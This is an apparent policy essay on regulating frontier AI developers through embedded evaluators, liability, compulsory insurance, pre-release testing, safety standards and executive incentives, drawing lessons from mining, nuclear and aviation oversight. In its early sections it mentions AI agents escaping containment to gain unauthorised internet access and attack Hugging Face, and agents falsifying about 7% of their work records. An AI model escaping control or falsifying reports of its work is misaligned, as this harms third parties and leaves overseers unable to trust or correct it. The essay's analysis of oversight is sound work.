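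The pending bills would have made a modest difference. The NSA reviews in the American AI Security Act take place before release, so they would probably not have covered a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover internal use, but the Secretary of Commerce would have had to learn of the danger in time and judge it catastrophic. An auditor working under the FRONTIER Act might have found the May warning if they had asked for records of unauthorised internet access.

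Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or expose safety or security failures. The Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify, and the agents' internet access in May probably would too. To keep the work manageable, they suggest periodic reports for less urgent events and anonymised or combined reports where possible. They also warn that if a duty to report begins only when a developer assesses a risk, the developer will have a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly, unless the law sets a minimum standard.

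OpenAI later asked California to toughen the law, which it had once opposed (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). By then, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes, and California's law had not required those disclosures either.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer for a long period, rather than visiting before a launch or after an accident. In September 2026, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

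Embedding evaluators in AI companies answers much of Kwon and Casper's criticism. An evaluator who is there every week can see internal models, follow small changes as they add up, and read the data behind a summary. At OpenAI, an embedded evaluator with access to the company's alerts would have had three chances to object before the attack: in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The evaluator might have agreed with the on-call staff each time, but would at least have had no stake in finishing the evaluation.

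The August investigation gives some idea of what such a person could see. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their unedited reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. That is far more than any state law requires a developer to show anyone, but the records covered only a small part of an experiment with tens of thousands of agents. About 7% of the records the team evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents, so an evaluator would need logs that the agents cannot alter.

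OpenAI also decided which evaluators to admit and what they could study, and it could remove any non-public information from their account except the general terms of the arrangement. Wijk and colleagues said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text. Still, an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may avoid awkward questions, and readers cannot tell when this has happened. A law could address this by letting a public agency choose the evaluators and set their scope, and by requiring evaluators to report serious dangers directly to the agency.

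Paying evaluators is a similar problem. METR took no money from OpenAI, which protected its independence, but an unpaid non-profit is unlikely to be able to keep permanent staff at every frontier developer. In Illinois, the developer will hire and pay its own auditor. It might be better to charge all large developers a levy and have an agency use the money to pay evaluators and assign them to companies. Illinois will already charge developers a share of the cost of administering its law, so such a levy would not be entirely new. Finding enough qualified people may be harder than finding the money. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

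Since the pledges, the main public steps have been toward outside review in general. OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act's audits on 15 September, the White House accord later that month included external auditors, and Anthropic's draft bill would require regular outside evaluation. None of these steps by itself gives an evaluator a desk at a developer, access to its alerts or the power to stop a test. A company could keep its pledge by admitting an evaluator who can neither see its alerts nor stop a test, and that evaluator would probably learn of the next escape no sooner than everyone else.

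Even a well-placed evaluator has to decide which odd results to pursue, and a law can't check that decision any better than it can check an engineer's. But the evaluator has no stake in the launch, and an engineer who noticed an odd result the evening before it could tell the evaluator.

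## Whether liability and minimum standards can make developers bear the risk

An embedded evaluator helps only if they notice the right things. Liability seems to avoid this difficulty, because a developer that expects to pay for whatever goes wrong doesn't need an outsider to tell it where to look for risks.

Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of a $100 million accident by two percentage points, preventing $2 million of expected harm. A company that has to pay for its accidents will buy the safeguard for $1 million but not for $3 million. In general, it will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, even if nobody who works there cares about the victims. It would also have a reason to pay the engineer for rewording her test requests, because an accident costs the company just as much when no rule covers the hazard.

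The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He argued that liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risks and how to reduce them. It also tends to cost less to run, because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for all the harm they might cause, or could escape a lawsuit. Both sets of conditions apply to frontier AI. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, but they could not pay for a catastrophe, and outsiders may be unable to trace an attack to them. Shavell thought that societies should generally use liability and regulation together.

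### When the damages exceed the assets

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) is about companies that cannot pay for all the harm they cause. A firm with assets A that causes harm H pays the smaller of the two. A precaution that lowers the chance of harm by Δp is worth Δp × H to society but only Δp × min(A, H) to the firm.

Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. It can halve that chance by spending $3 billion. Doing so would reduce expected harm to society by $5 billion (0.5% of $1 trillion) but reduce the firm's expected liability by only $0.5 billion (0.5% of $100 billion), so a purely self-interested firm would decline. It would accept only if it had more than $600 billion to lose. A high share price does not guarantee this, because much of a developer's market value comes from expected future profits, which a disaster could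 wipe out before any court awarded damages.

The firm also has no reason to make a disaster smaller unless doing so would bring the damages below what it owns. A precaution that reduced the harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion would save society $8 billion in expectation but would save the firm nothing. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil wrote in Noema magazine that a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care about additional harm.

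The problem is a little less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. A firm that takes the precaution owes nothing, so it saves the whole 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. That is still not enough to justify spending $3 billion, but the firm would now accept a precaution costing $0.8 billion. It would decline that precaution under strict liability, where it has to pay even if it was careful. The advantage of a negligence rule disappears if the court cannot tell that the firm skipped the precaution.

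The possibility of bankruptcy also has a small effect in the other direction. A firm that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway, so in that case the spending costs it nothing. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, credits this point to Randolph Beard and notes that it matters little when disasters are unlikely. In the example, the effect lowers the effective cost of the precaution by about $15 million out of $3 billion.

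Liability can also fail for ordinary harms, partly because small companies become judgment-proof at much lower levels of harm than large ones. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes this problem among companies that sell AI legal advice, many of which are young and have little money. These companies often limit their liability in their terms of service. The customers they harm may have used AI because they could not afford a lawyer, and they would need one to sue.

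### Charging for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes the most ambitious fix. It argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. Weil therefore wants courts to charge for that risk before a catastrophe happens, by adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that came close to something much worse. The added damages would reflect the larger danger.

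In the example, the firm could not pay $900 billion of the $1 trillion, so it ignores $9 billion of expected harm. Suppose the same dangerous behaviour also has a 30% chance of causing a small accident. Punitive damages of $30 billion for the small accident would add $9 billion to the firm's expected costs. If the precaution halves the chance of both events, it now saves the firm $4.5 billion in expected punitive damages as well as the original $0.5 billion. The total of $5 billion equals what the precaution saves society, so the firm buys it.

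The method works only if near misses are fairly common. If the small accident had only a 5% chance of happening, the damages would have to be $180 billion, which the firm could not pay. Weil acknowledged in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that his method would not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. He also thought it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to hold the first lab in a race responsible for the harm its rivals cause by hurrying to catch up.

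A firm might also prevent the near misses without reducing the catastrophic risk. Suppose that for $1 billion it can halve the chance of the small accident without affecting the chance of the large one. This saves it $4.5 billion, so it spends the money. The $3 billion precaution would now save it only another $2.75 billion, so it declines. In an online discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that this could be a problem. He proposed basing the damages largely on how closely the small harm and the large risk rise and fall together. This is sensible, but a court would have to estimate that relationship, as well as the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

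The attack on Hugging Face is the kind of case Weil has in mind, since it did limited damage but suggested that worse was possible. Someone would still have to sue, and Hugging Face's new owner, Nvidia, may not want to sue one of its own customers. American law would also have to change because, as Weil explains in the same post, it requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. The strict liability he prefers would make cases easier to win, but it would give up the small advantage that negligence has against judgment-proof firms.

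Other scholars expect less from the courts. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung thought tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024) replied to them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warned that strict liability could hurt the people it protects if it raises the cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety is worth. His objection is more serious for frequent, modest harms than for a catastrophe that nobody could fully insure against.

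### Compulsory insurance

A government could instead make developers buy insurance. A judgment-proof firm will not buy enough by choice, because it would be paying for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims. If it must insure the full $1 trillion, a fair premium is $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it. The firm then spends $3 billion on the precaution to save $5 billion in premiums, before any accident occurs.

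This works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm has taken the precaution. If it can't, the premium will be the same with or without the precaution, and the firm will have even less reason to be careful, because someone else will pay. The insurer must also be able to pay. An insurer that would go bankrupt after losing $200 billion would lower the premium by only $1 billion if the firm took the precaution, so the firm still wouldn't take it.

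There is some evidence that insurance requirements help with smaller risks. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's study of oil and gas producers in Texas, where environmental harm fell after the state made it harder for small producers to avoid liability through bankruptcy. But insurers do not always make their customers safer. Trout notes that some have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have underpriced policies to win business or helped customers hide information.

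Trout expects insurance to do the most good for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers, because a company that harms its own customers already loses business. His examples, from December 2025, include a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. The attack on Hugging Face seven months later was similar. For frontier AI, he recommends a narrow insurance mandate that covers catastrophes and encourages the industry to form one specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers. The mandate would ban insurers owned by a single company, known as pure captives, because the company would in effect be insuring itself. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, but says it did not fund this research.

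A mutual insurer would have a reason to watch every member closely, because members would pay for each other's disasters. But a handful of developers could not raise $1 trillion between them. Two of Trout's earlier papers offered different answers to this problem. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommended copying the rules for nuclear power, where the plant's operator alone is liable, regardless of fault, but only up to a limit that it must insure. Trout described this as "not a substitute for regulation", and nobody in the industry pays for harm above the limit.

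*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure the worst risks and charge developers a fee based on how dangerous those risks are. The government would estimate the danger by surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honest answers, it would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks people for their own view and a prediction of what others will say, then rewards people whose views turn out to be more common than predicted. Even a judgment-proof firm would have to pay the fee, because it is due before any disaster. But the fee's accuracy would depend on the experts' estimates, which could be wrong even if they were honest.

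### Testing before release

Testing can reduce the judgment-proof problem. Before a test, the firm in the example faces a 1% chance of losing $100 billion and may accept that risk. If a test shows that the model is certain to cause the disaster, the firm would lose everything by releasing it. The firm will then hold the model back, even though it could pay only a tenth of the damages.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer who chooses how novel to make an algorithm. More novelty makes the algorithm more useful but its side effects less certain. The developer can release the algorithm at once or first test it on a small group, which reveals the side effects. The developer suffers from them as much as any one household does but ignores everyone else's losses. If a user gains u and each household loses ϕ<sup>2</sup>, the developer releases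 the algorithm whenever ϕ<sup>2</sup> is no more than u. But all N households and the developer bear that loss, so release is worthwhile for society only if ϕ<sup>2</sup> is no more than u/(N + 1).

If a developer must pay for all the harm its algorithm causes, it makes the same choices society would. If its liability is capped at its revenue, it still withdraws an algorithm after a bad test, but it tests too rarely and chooses the wrong level of novelty. Combining this capped liability with a required test before every release corrects both mistakes whenever the benefit of the test outweighs the delay. Requiring regulatory approval without liability does not correct both, because developers still design algorithms that are too risky.

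In a later version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) allowed the developer to be more optimistic than the public, and concluded instead that liability fails even for a firm that can pay in full. In the earlier example, suppose the firm has unlimited assets but believes the chance of disaster is 0.1% instead of 1%. It thinks halving the chance would save it $0.5 billion, so it declines the precaution, just as the judgment-proof firm did. A tax on the expected harm could correct for optimism if the regulator knew how optimistic each developer was. But optimists would owe more, so they would pretend to be less optimistic.

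Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommended approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must test it, and on how many people. After a test, it decides whether to allow the release. This works even if the developer is optimistic and has few assets, because the developer's expectations no longer determine whether the algorithm is tested or released.

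However, the model measures welfare using the public's beliefs, which the regulator shares. It therefore assumes that the regulator judges the risk correctly and is not evidence that real regulators would. Both versions also assume that harm grows with the number of users, so a small test does little harm. But the attack on Hugging Face came out of a test, so a rule that required testing without secure containment could increase that kind of risk.

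### When a minimum standard makes a product less safe

A minimum standard avoids some of these difficulties because a firm has to meet it before anything goes wrong. But one company often builds a general model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as a hospital chatbot. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) showed that when two companies divide the work this way, a safety standard for the finished product can make that product less safe.

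In the game, a developer makes the general model and a specialist adapts it. A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of them. The developer then decides how much safety to build in. Finally, the specialist adds more and sells the product, and the two share the revenue. Either can walk away if it would lose money.

In a simple version, the revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and the two companies split it equally. A company that adds x to the product's safety receives x/2 in extra revenue and pays x<sup>2</sup>, so its profit is highest when x is 0.25. Without regulation, both companies add this amount and the product's safety reaches 0.5. The table shows how this changes under two kinds of standard.

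| Standard | Safety from developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| **0.49 for the specialist only** | 0 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| **0.50 for the developer, 1 for the specialist** | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

A standard of 0.49 can end the developer's safety work, even though the product would have been safer than that without the standard. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever the developer does, so it leaves all the safety work to the specialist, who does it for almost no profit. The final product is only slightly less safe in this example, but losing the developer's safety work would matter a great deal if some dangers can only be fixed in the original model.

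Laufer and colleagues proved that in every version of their simple game where the two companies share the revenue, some weak standard has this effect. A standard above the unregulated level of safety cannot have this effect, but if it is too high, the specialist gives up and there is no product. In the June 2025 version of the paper, which also includes the product's performance, a standard for the developer alone never reduces safety. Weak standards for both companies can reduce it, but strong enough ones can make the product safer and both companies richer, as in the last row of the table. Each company would like to do more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the fine solved this same problem for the two competing firms.

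Most of the frontier laws now in force put their main duties on developers, so they largely avoid this trap. A health or banking regulator could still create it by setting a low standard for the chatbots it oversees. Here too, managers who valued safe design for its own sake could solve the problem without a rule, because the developer gains only 0.0575 by leaving the work to the specialist.

The model is less informative about catastrophe because it treats safety as a single number that everyone can measure and assumes that one company can make up for whatever safety the other leaves out. If an AI system escapes before its developer releases it, no specialist has had a chance to make it safer.

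### The people who decide

All these measures act on the firm, but the people who make its decisions bear little of its losses. A penalty falls mainly on shareholders. The people who approve a launch receive salaries and bonuses, own some of the shares, and may leave before anything goes wrong.

Suppose an executive owns $40 million of shares in the developer with the $3 billion precaution, and will receive a $1 million bonus if its new model launches on time. Taking the precaution would delay the launch, but it would also lower the chance that the company goes bankrupt from 1% to 0.5%, which is worth $200,000 to her. The bonus is worth more, so she launches on time without the precaution. If the disaster would take five years to arrive, and each year there is a one in five chance that she leaves and sells her shares, the precaution is worth only about $66,000 to her.

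Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, because the lower premium would show up in the company's accounts while she is still there. If the precaution saved the company $5 billion in premiums and cost $3 billion, it would raise the company's value by about 2% and the value of her shares by about $800,000, but she would still prefer the bonus. A board that faced the full cost of a disaster would have good reason to stop paying such a bonus. But it can reward care only if it can see it, and care is much harder to see than a launch date.

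Clawback, which means taking back pay already received, can make her bear more of the risk. From 2015, British regulators required banks to be able to recover bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them, which is longer than many executives stay in a job. A similar rule for AI companies would stop her from escaping the loss by leaving. But if the rule applied only after a disaster, she could lose no more than her $40 million, and the precaution would again be worth $200,000 to her. If she instead forfeited the shares when caught skipping a required precaution, a 10% chance of being caught would give her an expected loss of $4 million. The deterrence condition would then hold for her personally, but someone would have to specify the precaution in advance.

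Personal liability could go further than clawback, since it can include prison or a ban from the industry. Fines alone would do little, because an executive has far less money to pay them with than her company does. The law would also have to stop the company from reimbursing her or insuring her against the penalty.

If a prosecutor must prove that an executive knew about the danger, she has a reason to avoid finding out, and might discourage the engineer from putting her three odd answers in writing. American food and drug law avoids this by holding executives responsible for violations they had the authority to prevent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who was fined $250 after inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses. A similar rule with a serious penalty would give executives a reason to seek out bad news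 and reward people who bring it. It could also drive careful people away from the job, since they might go to prison for a mistake they did not know about.

Clawback and personal liability work best for people whose decisions leave a record, such as the executive who approves a launch. They would seldom reach an engineer who doesn't report an odd result.

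## What inspections, audits and accidents in other industries show

The theoretical case for fines and audits depends on companies responding to them as predicted. Hazardous industries have been subject to outside enforcement for decades, and in a few cases chance determined which firms faced more of it, which makes the effects easier to measure.

### Random inspections in California

Inspectors usually visit workplaces that have just had an accident or a complaint. These workplaces tend to have more injuries than others, which can make inspections look useless, but their injury rates often fall after a bad year anyway, which can make inspections look more effective than they are. Between 1996 and 2006, however, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries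 with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen.

After an inspection, firms had 9.4% fewer injuries a year than the comparison firms and 26% lower injury costs. The improvement seemed to last at least five years, the longest period studied. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms cut jobs or closed more often. They also found no effect on sales, but that estimate was imprecise, with a range from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise.

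Levine told a congressional committee that the team had used workers' compensation claims to count injuries because an inspection often makes a firm keep better injury logs. After the federal agency fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large plants more than doubled. A new AI law could likewise seem to increase incidents when it only made developers report them.

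The agency chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers had to pick the comparison firms themselves because they did not know which other firms had been in the draw. This weakness is not apparent from the study's title. Because of it, a review by the U.S. Department of Labor rated the causal evidence as moderate, although the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections.

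The same researchers later studied 13,251 workplaces that had been in a federal inspection lottery, which gave them a randomized control group. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, being selected for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). About a fifth of the selected workplaces were never inspected in that time and about a quarter of the others were inspected later, so the 3% probably understates the effect of an inspection. Even so, the Californian estimate of 9.4% now looks high.

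These studies are good evidence that enforcement can make ordinary firms somewhat safer without first replacing their staff. They are weaker evidence about firms where nobody cares about safety, because the researchers did not measure what managers wanted. The savings suggest that managers were not simply pursuing profit carefully, since a firm doing that might have made the same changes before an inspector arrived. Injuries cost an average firm and its insurer about $25,000 a year in workers' compensation, so a 26% cut saved about $6,600 a year, and the study detected no offsetting harm to the business.

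Inspections may therefore have worked partly because inspectors told managers about hazards they had overlooked, a possibility Levine raised. An inspector can point out an unguarded saw to the owner of a small factory, but the staff at a frontier developer will usually know more about the hazards than the inspector does.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. It let each company choose and pay its own auditor, as Illinois will let AI developers do. Auditors needed relevant degrees, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence over a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

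Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For two years, about half of the plants, randomly chosen, had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. The researchers paid these auditors 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a fifth of these auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

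Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported readings within the legal limit. The new one reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of action by the regulator. For particulates, the dust and soot in a plant's smoke, auditors under the old arrangement had reported 7% of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59%, according to a summary of the research by Duflo and colleagues.

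Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants in the new scheme. So the reform did not work merely by attracting more honest auditors. This is some of the best evidence that institutions can do without good motives, since the auditors' characters presumably did not change from one plant to the next.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not tell from the experiment which ones mattered. A state that copied only the random assignment might not get the same results, because an assigned auditor could still take a bribe or skip the measurements. The scheme also relied on a regulator that acted on bad readings. The regulator's files on the plants in the study recorded 4,269 warnings, penalties and other actions over about four years.

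An AI agency could copy most of this. It could assign evaluators at random, pay them from a levy, and have a second team rerun a fifth of their tests. The reruns would expose an evaluator who had made too few attempts at each test. But if both teams used the same list of tests, their results could agree while both missed a danger that the list didn't cover. Paying evaluators for agreeing with the second team could also discourage them from reporting an odd result that the second team might not find.

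### Safety paperwork in Australian mines

The American state laws on frontier AI leave developers to write their own safety plans, which is a form of management-based regulation. The mining industry has long experience with this approach. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, studied 13 Australian mines owned by two companies, which they called Minerals Inc and Coal Company. They interviewed 163 people, from chief executives to miners, and ranked the mines by safety performance.

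Minerals Inc went well beyond what the law required. It imposed the same safety standards, audits and reporting at all its mines, and its recorded incidents fell steadily. Yet the worst of the five mines studied performed about twice as badly as the best. Coal Company adopted common standards later and more reluctantly, partly because the government had begun to demand formal safety systems. The gap among its eight mines was similar.

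Mistrust was common at the worst mines. At one, miners had to fill in a safety card before each shift and each new job, thinking through what might go wrong, but they often took a week's cards home and filled them in ahead of time. Workers elsewhere kept quiet about incidents because they feared getting "nailed for something". Bosses humiliated several junior supervisors for making safety decisions that slowed production.

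These miners presumably cared about safety, since they were the people most likely to get hurt. But some thought the procedures existed to protect management from blame. At Coal Company, managers told crews to put safety first and then scolded them for the time they spent on the cards. The study therefore supports the importance of trust, and of safety culture generally, more than the importance of safety motivation. It also fits the view that rules and culture depend on each other, because the same corporate system did more good at mines where people trusted their managers.

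Better rules would have solved only part of the problem. An inspector can measure a guardrail's height even if the miners trust no one, but cannot easily tell whether a miner thought about a job before ticking the card. Gunningham and Sinclair doubted that precise rules could cover the varied conditions across mines. They also thought more auditing could make matters worse, because many middle managers saw it as a way to shift blame onto them. The best mines consulted their crews and answered complaints, and one manager had shut down his whole mine to deal with a safety problem.

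After a mining disaster in New South Wales, politicians pressed inspectors to prosecute companies instead of advising them. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Regulation and the role of trust*, found that advising companies could leave inspectors too close to the industry, but that the harsher approach could be "equally counterproductive".

Interviews at 13 mines cannot establish cause and effect, and injuries may have created the mistrust. The researchers also deliberately included both leading and lagging sites, so the differences between mines may be larger than usual. The formal systems were still useful. Australian mining has become much safer since the 1990s, a period in which companies were adopting them.

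### The hole at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had far more supervision than any AI developer has today, including permanent on-site inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In March 2002, workers repairing cracks in the reactor's lid found a hole in it about the size of a football. Acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through some 17 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick was still holding back the reactor's highly pressurised water.

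The rules already covered the danger in general terms. The plant's licence allowed no leaks through the reactor vessel wall, and in 1988 the NRC had told plants to find acid leaks before they damaged steel. The staff knew that acid deposits had been building up on the lid for years. They blamed leaky joints higher up, a familiar and less serious problem, much as the engineer could call her three odd answers noise. Engineers had proposed larger openings so that workers could inspect and clean the whole lid, but managers kept postponing the work. From 1999, rust and acid clogged some air filters so quickly that staff had to replace them every day or two.

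The regulator also missed chances to catch the problem. During a shutdown in 2000, an NRC inspector at the plant received a report on the deposits but did not recognise what they meant. In 2001, after workers at a plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in a similar lid, the NRC wanted vulnerable plants to carry out inspections by the end of the year. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down, but the company asked for more time and they agreed on a shutdown date of 16 February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had made this decision largely to limit the company's costs. Juries convicted two company employees of misleading the NRC about earlier inspections.

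If the NRC had made plants examine the bare metal of the whole lid whenever they refuelled, someone would probably have found the damage much sooner. The NRC knew enough in 1988 to write that rule, and it imposed similar requirements in 2003, after the hole had shown the need for them. Staff who cared more about safety would probably have found the damage sooner too, because the evidence was visible and somebody only had to insist on finding out where the rust was coming from.

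The plant stayed shut for two years, at a cost of about $600 million. The company had a strong financial interest in avoiding that loss, but such an interest doesn't motivate managers who don't expect the loss. The company's own investigation blamed managers for focusing on production and doing the minimum to satisfy the regulator.

The case also suggests that evaluators embedded in AI companies for years may come to share those companies' assumptions. The NRC's inspectors had constant access to the plant and no stake in its output, as such evaluators are supposed to have, yet they interpreted the deposits much as the staff did.

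The NRC has since tried to influence safety culture directly. It published a policy statement on it in 2011, though Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, complained that the statement did not require plants to have a good safety culture. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, credits the NRC in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) with repeatedly stepping in to restore a healthy culture at plants. The group adds that surveys of the NRC's own employees found too many who feared reprisals.

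### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

American rules forbid aircraft designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe. But Boeing rated a failure of MCAS as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. So although the rule was precise, Boeing largely judged for itself whether it applied.

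People at Boeing had reason to doubt that judgement. According to a House Transportation Committee report (2020), a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the problem in a 2012 simulator test, and called the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In 2015 an engineer asked colleagues whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing later gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail, and the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know about it learned of the change only after the first crash.

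Kroll and colleagues note that Boeing also argued to regulators that the system had worked well in a military tanker. But the MAX version differed in important ways from the tanker's, which, for example, compared two sensors. The European Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models could encourage AI developers to make the same kind of argument.

Boeing had a strong commercial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. In 2016 Boeing surveyed the employees who acted for the FAA, and 39% of those who answered said they had perceived possible undue pressure.

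Some people at Boeing did care about safety. The test pilot gave the right answer and the engineer asked the right question, but neither controlled the design. After the crashes, Boeing changed the software so that MCAS compares both sensors and does not keep pushing the nose down, which would very probably have prevented both accidents. One person with authority over the design and a serious concern for safety could have ordered this change years earlier. The FAA could also have insisted on it if its own staff had assessed the danger using all the test results. In 2020 Congress chose to strengthen the rules by requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems and giving the FAA approval over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf.

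Better information alone would not have been enough. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA had the legal power to ground the fleet, but it chose to warn pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came 19 weeks after the first.

Davis-Besse and the MAX show how supervision can fail, but not how often it does. Both cases are famous because things went wrong, and nobody keeps a comparable list of the leaks that inspectors caught or the designs that Boeing's authorised employees sent back. American airlines also carried billions of passengers in these years with very few deaths.

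### Surveys of safety culture

Investigators almost routinely blame accidents on a poor safety culture. A fairer test also includes organisations that had no accident. Researchers can survey employees at many workplaces about how seriously their employer takes safety, then compare the answers with accident rates. They often call what these surveys measure the safety climate.

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, summarised three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. Workplaces with a better safety climate had fewer accidents and injuries. The average correlations were between about −0.2 and −0.4, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Safety climate would therefore account for roughly 5–15% of the differences in accident rates.

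One of the three, by Jeremy Beus and colleagues (2010), found an average correlation of −0.24 across 11 studies. It also found that injuries predicted the climate better than the climate predicted injuries, as we would expect if people think less of their employer after a colleague gets hurt. Sharon Clarke's meta-analysis (2006) suggests the opposite, because the link was stronger in studies that counted accidents after the survey (0.35) than in those that counted earlier accidents (0.22). However, only six of her studies counted later accidents.

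In the summer of 2010, Morrow and colleagues also surveyed 2,876 people at 63 nuclear sites, 97% of those in the United States, and compared each site's average survey score with 11 measures of performance in that year and the next. Of the 22 correlations, 13 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. Sites with higher scores tended to have fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns (a correlation of −0.37 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011). The scores were not significantly correlated with the rate of ordinary workplace accidents, so a plant with few injuries may still run its reactor badly.

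*I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* reports that the survey questions closest to safety motivation were the least useful. Average agreement with statements such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns" was 6.54 out of 7. Asking AI engineers whether they care about safety would probably reveal just as little. Questions about whether staff promptly report problems were better at distinguishing good sites from bad ones. Managers almost always rate their organisation's culture more highly than the workforce does, so the results also depend on whom researchers ask.

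Even a strong correlation would not show that culture prevents accidents, because something else may affect both. Suppose well-funded plants have newer equipment and happier staff. If funding has a correlation of 0.6 with survey scores and −0.6 with shutdowns, then scores and shutdowns will have a correlation of 0.6 × (−0.6) = −0.36 even if culture has no effect. The nuclear study found almost exactly this correlation for 2010.

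Reverse causation is also possible, since repeated shutdowns can lower the staff's opinion of their managers. Using the following year's results only partly solves this, because a badly run plant tends to stay badly run. Several of the performance measures were inspectors' judgements of how people at the plant worked, so they partly measured the culture itself. Morrow and colleagues accepted that their study could not establish cause. A trial that improved the culture at randomly chosen plants would be more convincing but hard to carry out.

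### What carries over to frontier AI

Most of this evidence comes from industries in which safety is easier to define and measure than it is at an AI company.

| | Workplaces, factories, reactors and aircraft | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Harms** | Injuries and pollution are frequent and easy to count | Ordinary harms are frequent but hard to count; no catastrophe has occurred |
| **Standards** | Settled limits and design codes | Few settled standards; developers largely write their own |
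| **Change** | Equipment lasts for decades | New models every few months |
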